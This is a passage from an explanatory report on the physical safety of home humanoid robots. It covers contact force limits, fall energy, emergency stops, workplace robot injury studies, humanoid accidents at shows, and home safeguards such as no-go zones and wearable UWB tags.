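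Gears make an arm feel heavier to anyone it hits. When someone pushes on a joint, they also have to spin the motor behind it, and the motor's resistance to being spun grows with the square of the gear ratio. The rotor feels 10,000 times as hard to get moving through a 100:1 gearbox as it would with no gears, but only 100 times as hard through a 10:1 gearbox. Motors that produce a lot of torque at low speed need less gearing, which makes the joint back-drivable, meaning that a person can move it by pushing on the arm. This softens collisions, and a person trapped by the arm may be able to push it off. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have some way to get free.

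A soft cover acts as a second spring in front of the flesh. If the pad has a stiffness of 25 N/mm and the hand behind it 75 N/mm, their combined stiffness is just under 19 N/mm, a quarter of the hand's, and the permitted speed doubles. But the pad compresses by 11 mm at the force limit of 280 N, so a thinner one would be fully compressed before the force got that high. The cover also spreads the force over a larger area, which lowers the pressure. Zanella and colleagues note that when pressure limits the speed, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area.

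Few makers had adopted soft covers by September 2025. Prather and Keller found that every humanoid in their survey had a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, except those made by 1X and Clone. Fingers are difficult to pad because a robot needs fairly thin, firm ones to pick up a fork.

Pagliarani and colleagues list several ways a robot that looks soft can still cause harm, including high speed, contact concentrated on a small area, and energy stored in its elastic parts. For instance, a stretched tendon can release its energy suddenly when the arm slips free of an obstacle.

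### Falls and the emergency stop

All of these measures reduce the energy of a moving arm. They do much less about the energy a robot has merely because it is standing up. A 30 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.85 metres above the floor releases

$$E = mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.85 \approx 250 \text{ J}$$

when it falls flat. An adult's chest absorbs less than 2 J at its limit. A person underneath wouldn't receive all 250 J, because some would go into the floor and the robot's own joints, but even 1% would be over the limit. For a humanoid of the average weight with the same centre of mass, the total is 550 J.

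Padding can't make up the difference. An ideal cushion, one that pushed back with a constant 280 N, would have to be 0.9 metres thick to absorb 250 J. The robot's weight is also a problem after the fall. A 30 kg robot presses down with 294 N, more than the clamping limit for any part of the body. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid of 60 kg or more could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person.

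The usual emergency stop is also dangerous on a humanoid, because it can make the robot fall. On a typical industrial arm, the button cuts power to the motors and brakes hold the joints in place. A standing humanoid has a high centre of mass above two small feet, and it stays up only because its motors keep making small corrections. Without them, any lean grows, roughly doubling every fifth of a second if the centre of mass is 0.85 metres high. A robot that is one degree off vertical will be on the floor in under two seconds, and perhaps sooner if its knees fold. Brakes don't prevent this, because a humanoid with locked joints still tips over.

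The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot stays powered until it reaches a stable position, such as kneeling, and then switches off. This takes time and needs a working battery, computer, balance sensor and set of leg motors, any of which may have the fault that made somebody press the button. If the robot's arm is pinning a child against a cupboard, a single button that cuts all the power isn't enough, because the arm must go limp immediately while the legs keep working so that the robot doesn't fall on the child and the parent trying to help.

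Prather and Keller explain that existing robot standards mostly assume a machine that is stable when it is off, and that ISO is drafting a separate standard for robots that balance. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) lists control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls among recent research trends.

A simpler remedy is to give the robot wheels and a wide, heavy base. Such a robot can stay upright with the power off, as long as it isn't reaching too far with a heavy load. Hello Robot's Stretch is built this way. The robot can't climb stairs, but that may be a worthwhile tradeoff in a one-floor home.

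### Is a weak robot a safe robot?

A light, slow, padded robot with weak motors is certainly safer than a heavy, fast one, but its body doesn't make it safe regardless of what its software does. Problems remain with children, frail adults, heavy chores, and accidents in which the robot doesn't touch anyone.

The limits are based on studies of adults. The participants in Mainz were healthy, and Behrens and Zimmermann chose people of working age because they are likely to work beside robots. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to robots outside industry, and DGUV excludes household robots from its guide. Neither table has a column for children or frail adults. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that acceptable limits depend on the user, and that contact near a premature baby's head, for example, would need separate evidence.

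Changing only the body mass in the formula from an adult's to a child's perversely allows the robot to move faster. If a toddler's 12 kg replaces the 40 kg effective mass of the adult chest, the permitted speed of the 6 kg arm rises from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s, because the lighter body moves away more easily and its flesh absorbs less energy. But the formula covers only the first contact, and a toddler who moves away this way is thrown backwards, perhaps onto the corner of a table.

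A robot can stay within its force limit and still knock over an adult who is unsteady on their feet. If a 60 kg person is standing still with their heels 10 cm behind their centre of mass, a steady backward push of about 45 N at chest height is enough to tip them over unless they step back. That is a third of the clamping limit for the chest. A healthy adult takes the step without thinking, but a frail one may fall and break a hip.

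At a chess tournament in Moscow, a Universal Robots arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Hamrikova and colleagues report that, according to the supplier, the robot had PFL and should have stopped on contact. They attribute the accident to poor integration and risk assessment, a rigid gripper and the lack of any sensor to detect a person. The system's designers had not allowed for a child behaving unpredictably.

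Motors too weak to exceed the force limits would also be too weak for some household jobs. Holding up a 10 kg laundry basket with one arm takes 98 N of upward force, which is more than the 65 N limit for the face. A stronger robot has to limit its force through sensors and software, which must distinguish the weight of the basket from the resistance of a person's face. A load also increases the arm's effective mass, which lowers its safe speed. With 5 kg in its gripper, the arm in the example may approach an adult's chest at only 0.6 m/s, and DGUV considers large, angular or heavy objects unsuitable for PFL.

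The force a current humanoid can exert is part of a legal dispute. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". The complaint alleges that the Figure 02 model produced more than enough force to do so in tests, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

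Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit the allegations in court. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that no trial had tested the claims as of early December 2026. Figure has replaced the 02 with the Figure 03. A family deciding whether to lease the new robot would find measurements of its contact forces, taken with the kind of gauge DGUV describes, more useful than a verdict on why Gruendel was dismissed.

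Finally, a robot can do harm without hitting anyone. One too weak to bruise an adult can still knock a kettle off the worktop or leave a pan where a child can reach it. Some features that make contact gentler can make this kind of accident more likely. If a toddler pulls on a back-drivable arm carrying a pot of boiling water, the arm gives way, as designed, and the water spills on the child.

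## What do injury records show?

Almost everything known about robot injuries comes from workplaces, because employers, insurers and governments record injuries there. Most of the evidence is in four studies, which cover injuries from bruises to deaths. Robot injuries are hard to find in American records because the injury coding system has had no separate code for robots. If a robot arm crushes a worker against a mould, the case may appear under moulding machinery. For the studies of US deaths and Ohio compensation claims, researchers therefore searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and read each match to check that a robot was involved.

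### Deaths and severe injuries in the United States

The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries is a government record that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 confirmed deaths involving robots from a search of this record. Stationary robots accounted for 34 (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 25 cases, running machinery caught or crushed the worker.

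In at least 24 cases, somebody was doing maintenance on the robot when the death occurred. Seventeen of those descriptions specify the work, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. But the later descriptions are more detailed, so the way people died may not have changed.

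The number of recorded robot accidents depends on the source. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for an industry association, cites a search of reports held by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. The search found 37 robot accidents between 1984 and 2013, 27 of them fatal. Layne used a broader source and found more deaths in a shorter period. Deaths have continued since. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker whose chest was crushed by a robot arm in February 2024. They also include an employee who died of natural causes, so simply counting the matches would include deaths that robots didn't cause.

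For nonfatal injuries, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots were involved in 54, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Hamrikova and colleagues add that pinching and pinning were among the most common ways stationary robots hurt people. A home humanoid could cause both kinds of injuries, since it has arms that work at hand height and a heavy body that moves around.

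The real number of severe accidents must be higher than 77. The reports cover only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions in 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same reports. The other states and territories run their own safety programmes. They include Michigan, a centre of car manufacturing, which had six of the 41 deaths Layne counted, as many as any other state.

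### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

The largest collection also includes minor injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of the state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. They found 2,399 possible claims using keywords that included common misspellings of "robot". Three reviewers read each claim and kept 1,076.

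Most of the injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical treatment or was off work for at most a week, and half of all claims cost $532 or less. But six workers were left permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total.

Many of the claims didn't involve a robot hitting anyone. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58%, a category that includes workers bumping into something themselves. Another 21% were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts or lifting robot equipment, and 11% were for slips, trips and falls.

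The reviewers also tried to work out what kind of robot was involved, whether it had a cage, and whether it was switched on. They had little information, since each description was only one to three sentences long.

| Feature | Claims by category | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Fixed base: 937 (87.1%); mobile: 64 (5.9%) | 75 (7.0%) |
| Type of use | Collaborative: 815 (75.7%); autonomous or automatic: 34 (3.2%) | 227 (21.1%) |
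| Cage | Caged: 150 (13.9%); uncaged: 336 (31.2%) | 590 (54.8%) |
| Power | Powered: 522 (48.5%); unpowered: 202 (18.8%) | 352 (32.7%) |

Uncaged robots appear in more than twice as many claims as caged ones, but this is weak evidence for fences because the reviewers couldn't classify more than half of the claims and nobody knows how many of Ohio's robots had cages. If more than about 70% of the robots were uncaged, the caged ones would have had more classified claims per robot.

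Nearly a fifth of the claims involved a robot that was switched off. Neither better perception nor a safer way of moving would have prevented those injuries. Similar injuries will probably happen in homes. If a 30 kg humanoid runs out of power in a hallway, somebody may trip over it, and somebody will have to lift it.

The reviewers coded 75.7% of claims as collaborative based on the type of application, so the figure doesn't show that "cobots" cause three-quarters of robot injuries. They counted assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as collaborative, so a worker loading parts for a large welding arm could fall into this group. Welders and related trades made more claims than any other occupation. Force-limited arms were rare for much of the period, and ISO published its contact limits only in 2016. The study doesn't identify which robots had force limits, so it can't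 show whether force-limited robots injure people more or less often than others.

Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for more than a week fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped. This is plausible, particularly since robot use was growing, so claims per robot probably fell even further.

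But the fall in claims has other possible explanations. Reported injury rates across American workplaces also fell by roughly half, and Ohio lost many factory jobs. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but the pandemic closed many factories for weeks in 2020. Some large employers may also have begun to insure themselves, which would remove their workers from the data. The fall is good news about robot safety in factories, but we can't tell from it how much fences, sensors, standards or training contributed.

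Claims in the service sector didn't fall, but the change from six in 2001 to eight in 2020 is too small to mean much. Of the sector's 158 claims over the period, 98 came from agency workers placed in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often don't know the workplace well and have had too little safety training. Visitors to a home with a robot are in a similar position, although they would usually have had no training.

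### Going inside the guard

The fourth study, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021), gives the most detail about what people were doing when a robot injured them. It covers 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. In 52% of them, the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and in 36% it collided with the worker. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

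Of the accidents, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was in operation. But Lee and colleagues explain that the workers in this last group were typically doing something out of the ordinary, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. The most common direct cause, in 148 accidents, was a worker entering a dangerous place or reaching for a dangerous part.

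The American deaths follow the same pattern. In 1984, investigators reported on a worker who had entered a die-casting robot's cell for maintenance without cutting the power. The robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole, according to OSHA's *Robotics* page. Layne describes another worker who was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. A third was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker.

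A robot waiting for a part or a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. When a worker goes in to clear a jam, the repair may restart the robot, as in the accident with the light-beam reflector. To prevent this, factories use lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and fits a padlock that keeps it off until the worker has left. Layne considers lockout, together with respect for the guarded area, the most effective way to prevent deaths from traditional industrial robots.

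Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour and trace much of it to haste, stress and heavy workloads. They want companies to include these factors in risk assessments. That seems sensible, but the term "unsafe behaviour" puts a lot of the blame on the worker. If workers have to reach past a guard every hour to keep production going, the guard is badly designed. In two of the three workplaces whose risk assessments Lee and colleagues examined, people normally worked within two metres of a robot with no barrier.

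Constraining the environment with a fence protects people only while they have no reason to go inside. Fences do prevent accidents, but injury records don't include prevented accidents, so the ones they do include are bound to involve people who went inside. A home robot would give its owner many reasons to go in. Figure's robot completed only a little over half of its attempts in rented homes, so a family that shut a similar robot in the laundry room would often have to go in to free a towel or pick up a dropped basket. They would need an equivalent of lockout that was quick enough to use every time. A gate switch would also need a restart interlock to keep the robot from starting again if the gate swung shut behind them.

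Better perception could have prevented some of these accidents. A robot that reliably checked for people within reach before moving would not have restarted with a worker in its cell. Sanders and colleagues recommend better guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. However, some of the workers were in the cell because a sensor was dirty or had stopped working, which is when a robot's perception is least reliable. Cameras may also be unable to see a hand inside a gripper or behind a drawer. Even if a home robot has excellent perception, its owner therefore needs a way to disable it that doesn't depend on the robot detecting them. As with the emergency stop, disabling a humanoid must not make it fall on the person trying to fix it.

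### Missing denominators

All four studies count injuries, but a family comparing two robots would want to know the rate:

$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{number of injuries}}{\text{hours people spend near the robot}}$$

None of the studies has the denominator of this fraction. Suresh and colleagues couldn't even calculate a rate per employee, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some companies.

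Counts of injuries or deaths can mislead without the number of robots in use or of people working near them. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, but deaths per robot probably fell considerably, because annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. Lee and colleagues report that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but the comparison doesn't adjust for South Korea having more robots per factory worker than any other country. Anandan argues that robot deaths are rare by comparing 27 in 30 years with 4,585 workplace deaths of all kinds in 2013. They are rare, but because most workers never go near a robot, the comparison doesn't show how dangerous robots are to those who do.

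Even a count of robots wouldn't be enough for a useful comparison. Two factories might each have 100 arms, but people would spend far more hours at risk if they worked beside the arms all day than if they entered the cells for ten minutes a week. The comparison would also have to separate fixed arms from mobile robots and force-limited arms from ordinary ones.

Injury records also leave out near misses. If a scanner stops an arm just short of someone's head, no one files an insurance claim. Near misses are far more common than injuries, and data on them would show whether a safeguard was working or people were merely lucky.

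Some improvements to injury records would be easy. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, an article on investigations of robot accidents in Washington State, calls for a standard classification of robot injuries. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports include the robot's model number. When Layne's study appeared, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots.

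The largest gap is the lack of evidence on the agent strategy. None of the four studies identifies a case where learned perception was the safeguard, whether it worked or failed. Layne thinks most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and the data end in 2017, before anyone had built a vision-language-action model. Factory records are good evidence of how guards fail, but they can't show whether a robot that relies on learned judgement would do better.

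### Humanoids in front of an audience

Humanoids have injured people outside factories, mostly at shows. In the best-documented case, a humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, China, on 12 November 2025. Her lip needed stitches and she lost four milk teeth, two of them during treatment, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that the show's supplier confirmed the robot was made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer.

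The museum says a human operator misjudged the safe distance and gave the robot a wrong command during a rehearsal. The girl's mother says there was no barrier, warning line or attendant, and that nobody has given the family the operator's training records or the robot's log. 紫牛新闻 reported on 23 August 2026 that the two sides had not agreed on compensation. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary from a few days later, mentions a settlement.

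In the better-known case, a video from 1 June 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a boy who is watching it do martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Urumqi, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The boy crouches in pain. His mother later said that he was not seriously hurt, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the parents went to the police. Children were standing close to the robot with no clear barrier separating them from it.

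Much of the rest is uncertain. The AI Incident Database says the robot was "likely" a Unitree G1 and that the exact cause of the kick is not established. The parents say that staff were steering the robot, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). If so, an operator may have started the kick at the wrong moment, or the robot may have drifted towards the crowd during a stored routine. The video doesn't establish the cause or show whether the robot had any function for detecting people. Accounts also differ on where the kick landed. Most reports say the boy's abdomen, but Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, says his chest.

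In a third case, a G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements in a test, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Databases list all three cases as AI incidents, but nothing in the reports suggests that the robots were using learned perception to keep people safe. The cases are better evidence of what happens when an operator doesn't constrain the environment, since a rope a few metres from the robot would probably have protected both children.

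A manager at a Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that robot shows have no common safety standard. Most operators keep the robot on a stage, or put up barrier tape and have someone watch, but they do this by choice. The magazine also reports several other accidents in 2026 in which performing robots hurt children or elderly people.

### No recorded injuries in homes so far

As of early December 2026, none of these studies, databases or news reports includes an injury from a humanoid or other general-purpose robot in a private home. Simpler household machines, such as robot mowers, have hurt people.

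This is weak evidence that home robots are safe, because very few homes have one. Injuries would also be easy to miss. The American and Korean studies cover people at work, so a toddler with a broken finger would not appear in any of them. The parents might take the child to a hospital, but nobody there has to record the robot's model.

Even a perfect record would mean little at first. Suppose that $N$ robots work in homes for a year and nobody gets hurt. If the true injury rate is $\lambda$ per robot per year and injuries are independent, the probability of such a record is $e^{-\lambda N}$. This falls to 5% when

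$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

so, at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only rates higher than $3/N$. With 1,000 robots, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries per 1,000 robots a year, which would mean 3,000 injuries a year in a million homes. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 robots to work for a year without injuring anybody.

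## Can a home and the people in it be fitted out for a robot?

Home robots won't have a useful safety record for years, so a cautious family might prefer to change the house instead of trusting the robot. Some measures are free, such as telling the children to stay out of the kitchen while the robot cooks. The most elaborate involve putting radio receivers in every room and a tag on every family member.

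### Zones, locks and labels

The simplest measure is a no-go zone, which the owner draws on the robot's map of the home, as owners of robot vacuums already do. It works only if the robot estimates its position correctly and stops in time. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports laboratory tests of a virtual boundary for factory vehicles, in which two small robots were driven at the boundary. Radio tags on the robots gave their positions, and a laptop sent a stop command when one of them crossed a line 30 cm short of the danger zone. The robot stopped in time on all 50 runs in only two of the nine set-ups, and in both it was moving at just 9 cm per second. Some of the largest overruns happened when another program kept the robot's computer busy.

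A home robot that finds its position with its own sensors doesn't depend on a laptop, so it may do much better. But a no-go zone restricts only the robot, so a baby can still crawl out of an off-limits nursery into the hall.

A locked door is more dependable because it works even if the robot's software fails. The lock has to resist the robot as well as the child, since a general-purpose robot can open ordinary doors and cupboards. Locks are probably most useful for dangerous objects. If the bleach and the sharp knives are in a locked cupboard, the robot can't leave bleach beside food or carry a knife past a toddler. This nearly removes the hazard, but the robot can no longer chop vegetables, and an adult has to lock the cupboard again after every use.

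Owners could also put printed codes or small radio tags on objects, so that the robot can look up warnings such as "sharp" or "never lift" instead of working them out from a picture. A code can identify a pan but can't show whether it is hot. A newly bought bottle of drain cleaner has no label, so the robot may treat it like a bottle of water. The household could instead let the robot touch only labelled objects. If someone forgot a label, the robot would then leave a chore undone rather than injure someone, but somebody would have to label every plate, toy and towel.

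### Sensors on the walls and ceiling

Fixed sensors can detect people without their cooperation, including visitors and babies. *An Informationally Structured Room for Robotic Assistance* (Tsuji, Martinez Mozos and colleagues, 2015) describes a room that combines several kinds of sensor to support elderly people and an assistive robot. *Assessing the Feasibility of Augmenting Fall Detection Systems* (Capra, Sapienza and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier systems, including one that used three radars to locate a person to within about 30 cm and another that used low-resolution cameras and was accurate to about 50 cm.

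Errors of this size matter because the robot has to add them to the distance it keeps from people. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) calculates this distance for a worker located by radio and thermal sensors around an industrial arm. With the worker more than a metre away, the position error was just over half a metre and the required distance was about 0.8 metres. Slowing the arm barely changed the required distance, because most of it came from the position error.

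The sensors also need power, a network and a clear view. A ceiling sensor may miss a toddler under the table. An installer can cover such gaps with more sensors, but new furniture, such as a bookcase, can create others. A simpler system would detect only whether anyone is in the room and, if so, keep the robot out, although ordinary motion detectors can miss a person asleep on the sofa. *A Multi-Sensor Fusion Approach Based on PIR and Ultrasonic Sensors* describes mounting the detectors on the robot to avoid the cost and complexity of fixed ones. The house then needs less equipment, but the family again relies on what the robot can detect.

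### Running the robot in an empty house

If everyone is out, the robot doesn't have to locate anybody. Many households already switch on a burglar alarm when they leave, and the last person out could start the robot in the same way. A switch on the front door, with a restart interlock, could stop it as soon as anyone came in.

Running the robot only when everyone is out fails if a parent starts it while a teenager is ill in bed. It also leaves pets alone with the robot. Nobody is there to notice a pan on fire, so this approach suits laundry and tidying better than cooking. The greatest drawback is that the people who most need help, such as frail or housebound people and the parents of a new baby, are usually at home.

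Scheduling a robot to work while people are out can greatly reduce their exposure to it. If it works three hours a day and the family is out for two of them, they spend at most one hour a day near the working robot instead of three.

House rules, like warnings in a factory, are the weakest safety measure, and families skip precautions they consider unnecessary. *Implementation difficulties and solutions for a smart-clothes assisted home nursing care program* reports that in one project, which included people with dementia, most family caregivers never switched on the front-door alarm because they didn't believe the person they cared for would go out alone.

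### How a radio tag locates its wearer

The remaining option is to put the equipment on people. The most accurate tags use ultra-wideband radio (UWB), which sends pulses about two nanoseconds long. A receiver sends a message, the tag replies after a fixed delay, and the receiver times the exchange. The distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,(T_{round} - T_{reply})}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $T_{round}$ the total time and $T_{reply}$ the tag's delay. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so the timing has to be extremely precise. A single receiver on the robot would measure how far away the wearer is. Several receivers at known points in the home, called anchors, can work out the wearer's position.

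For *On-device Detection of Wearer-induced NLOS on Chest-worn UWB Tags*, Gallacher, Le and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million distance measurements from tags worn on five people's chests. In one test, 90% of the errors were under 16 cm when nothing blocked the signal. When the wearer's body blocked it, the errors reached 10 metres.

The wearer's body absorbs much of the direct pulse, and the receiver may then mistake a later reflection, perhaps from a wall, for the direct signal. The wearer seems further away than they are because the reflection has travelled further. In one example, the reflection arrived 48 nanoseconds late, which added 14 metres to the measured distance. A robot that relied on this measurement would keep moving. A chest tag is also least accurate when the wearer has their back to the robot and can't see it coming.

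Software can detect many of these blocked signals. The methods that Gallacher and colleagues compared were right 86% to 93% of the time on average, and nearly always when the body blocked the signal most heavily. But the robot would still lack a good measurement, so it would have to stop or use another sensor.

Walls and furniture cause similar errors. Polo-Rodríguez, Valera and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking daily paths in home contexts with RSSI fingerprinting based on UWB*, tracked people going about their day in two flats, with an average error of about 50 cm. They used signal strength instead of timing, and trained a model on readings that the residents had used a tablet to label with their position. Each new home needs its own labelled readings, and moving a wardrobe may make some of them outdated.

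*UWB/BLE Tracking System for Elderly People Monitoring* describes a tag that can transmit less often to save battery power, but this makes tracking less accurate. If a tag transmits once a second, its wearer can walk 1.6 metres between signals.

### Vests in warehouses

Amazon uses wearable devices in warehouses where wheeled robots carry shelves around a fenced area. Workers occasionally have to go in to pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes a worker strapping on a belt that makes the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change route. Amazon says 25 to 30 people on a shift wear the vest version at one Californian site. They activate it before walking onto the robots' floor. TechCrunch reports that Amazon introduced the vest at more than 25 sites and uses it alongside physical barriers and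 the robots' own obstacle detection.

Amazon's vests are dependable because the fence keeps out people who aren't wearing one, so the robots can normally treat a place with no vest signal as empty. A family that bought only the tags would have no such fence, so their robot couldn't safely assume that a place with no tag signal was empty.

A European research project developed a similar SafetyVest, which everyone entering the area shared with robots has to wear. Robots would have to stop 6 metres from the wearer, according to *UWB Propagation Characteristics of Human-to-Robot Communication in Automated Collaborative Warehouse* (2020), but few homes have a room that long. The vest has antennas on the chest and back, which should help when the body blocks one of them. Using simulations, *Analysis of Safe Ultrawideband Human-Robot Communication in Automated Collaborative Warehouse* (Ivšić, Šipuš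 and colleagues, 2020) found that a wearer lying on the floor could be in a blind spot, depending on which way the antenna pointed. The same could happen to a crawling baby wearing the vest.

Trials in homes and care homes have mostly used tags to find people, not to keep robots away from them. Capra and colleagues came closer to the second use by pairing an ultra-wideband (UWB) tag with a small home robot and locating tags to within 20 cm. But the robot was meant to drive up to someone who might have fallen, and they tested the system in a laboratory with a tag that nobody was wearing.

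### A missing tag looks like a missing person

Engineers can design a gate switch so that a broken wire stops the robot. A simple tag system, by contrast, lets the robot keep moving when the battery in a child's tag dies. With a dead battery, the robot receives no signal from the tag, whether the child is at school or standing right behind it.

One remedy is to let the robot move only while it regularly receives a signal from every tag in the household. Hodge and colleagues' requirements for their boundary include stopping after any hardware, software or communication failure, but they did not test this. Family members would have to sign out when they left home, or the robot would stay idle while they were out. The table shows which problems this rule solves.

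| Situation | What the robot receives | Does stopping on silence help? |
|---|---|---|
| A battery runs out | Nothing | Yes |
| Someone takes their tag off for a bath | A normal signal from the bathroom shelf | No |
| A visitor comes in without a tag | Nothing, and the robot expects nothing | No |
| A baby lies on top of the tag | A weak signal, or a distance that is too long | Only if the signal disappears |
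| An attacker jams the radio | Nothing | Yes |
| An attacker forges the signal | A plausible signal with the wrong distance | No |

Wearable tags are less reliable around bathing, because people take them off. Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Application of Indoor Positioning Systems in Nursing Homes*, tracked 15 residents of a home in Taiwan with Bluetooth tags. The residents might forget to put a wristband back on after a bath, so the researchers attached the tags to crutches and wheelchairs instead. That is a sensible way to find a missing resident, but a robot using such a tag would avoid the wheelchair rather than the person. *Design of a seniors and Alzheimer's disease caring service platform* notes that older people often aren't wearing their devices beside the bed or in the bathroom, where many of their falls happen.

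Some people also refuse to wear sensors. In the home-care programme with the door alarm, seven participants did not wear their sensor vest at night. After a nurse explained why it mattered, two agreed to wear it and five still refused.

Experience with alarm pendants, which older people wear so they can call for help, is similar. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. When someone with an alarm fell while alone and couldn't get up, they didn't use the alarm 80% of the time. This figure overstates the problem for a robot tag, which nobody has to press, because some of these people were wearing their pendant but chose not to call. But others had left it on a chair or bedside table, and one pendant failed because of a power cut the day before.

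A few lapses per person add up in a family. If each of four people wears a working tag 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are wearing one only 81% of the time. During the other 19%, a robot that assumes nobody is there when it gets no signal may be moving around someone it can't locate, while one that moves only when it can confirm that everyone is wearing a tag would stand idle.

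Visitors could borrow a tag at the door, but someone would have to remember to offer one. A baby's tag has to be moved to the new clothes at every change, and the baby must not be able to open it, because a swallowed button battery can cause severe burns. A dog could wear a tag on its collar, but the robot would stop every time the dog came near.

Forged signals are a smaller worry for most families, because the attacker has to be near the house. To cause an injury, the attacker would need to make the wearer seem further from the robot. Protection for UWB car keys is mainly designed to stop a thief from making the key seem closer, so a robot maker couldn't reuse it unchanged.

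### A kitchen aisle 1.1 metres wide

Even if every sensor works and everyone cooperates, the robot still needs enough room to stop, and kitchens are small. The table applies the formula for speed and separation monitoring, using the sensors and brakes from the factory example.

| Robot's speed towards the person | Gap required |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.45 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.00 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.80 m |
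| Almost zero | 0.62 m |

Even a nearly motionless robot needs to be 0.62 metres from a person, because the person can walk 0.32 metres during the system's reaction time, and the allowances for reach and measurement error add another 0.3 metres.

A robot takes up much of the space in an aisle 1.1 metres wide. iTeh's *January 2026* (2026), an article about a new European standard for testing how well household robots perform, gives a maximum width of 0.7 metres so that robots fit through ordinary doors. A robot that wide leaves 0.4 metres of the aisle for both a person's body and the gap between them. A robot 0.45 metres wide would leave 0.65 metres.

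There is more room along the aisle. If it is 3 metres long and the 0.7-metre robot stands in the middle, there are 1.15 metres of clear floor toward each end. That is too little for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, which would have to stop or slow down whenever anyone came in.

With a tag on the chest, the gap has to be larger, because the wearer's hand can be about 0.7 metres in front of the tag. Adding 0.32 metres for walking and 0.16 metres for the tag's error in clear view gives 1.18 metres, which is wider than the whole aisle even though the robot is barely moving.

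Under this rule, the robot can do only the chores that keep it at a distance from people. It can fold towels on one side of a large living room while the family watches television on the other, or empty the dishwasher after everyone has left the kitchen. It can't load the dishwasher while somebody clears the table, hand over a cup of coffee, or help a person out of a chair. Those jobs require it to come within reach of people, whose safety then depends on contact limits and the robot's judgement. A toddler could also stop all work by following the robot around, and stopping isn't safe if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

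### The best case for changing the house

Many homes already have safety equipment such as stair gates, socket covers and smoke alarms. These work even if a toddler doesn't understand the danger, and few people would say they make a home feel like a factory. A family with a stair gate at the kitchen door would only have to add an interlock, and might need it for just a few years.

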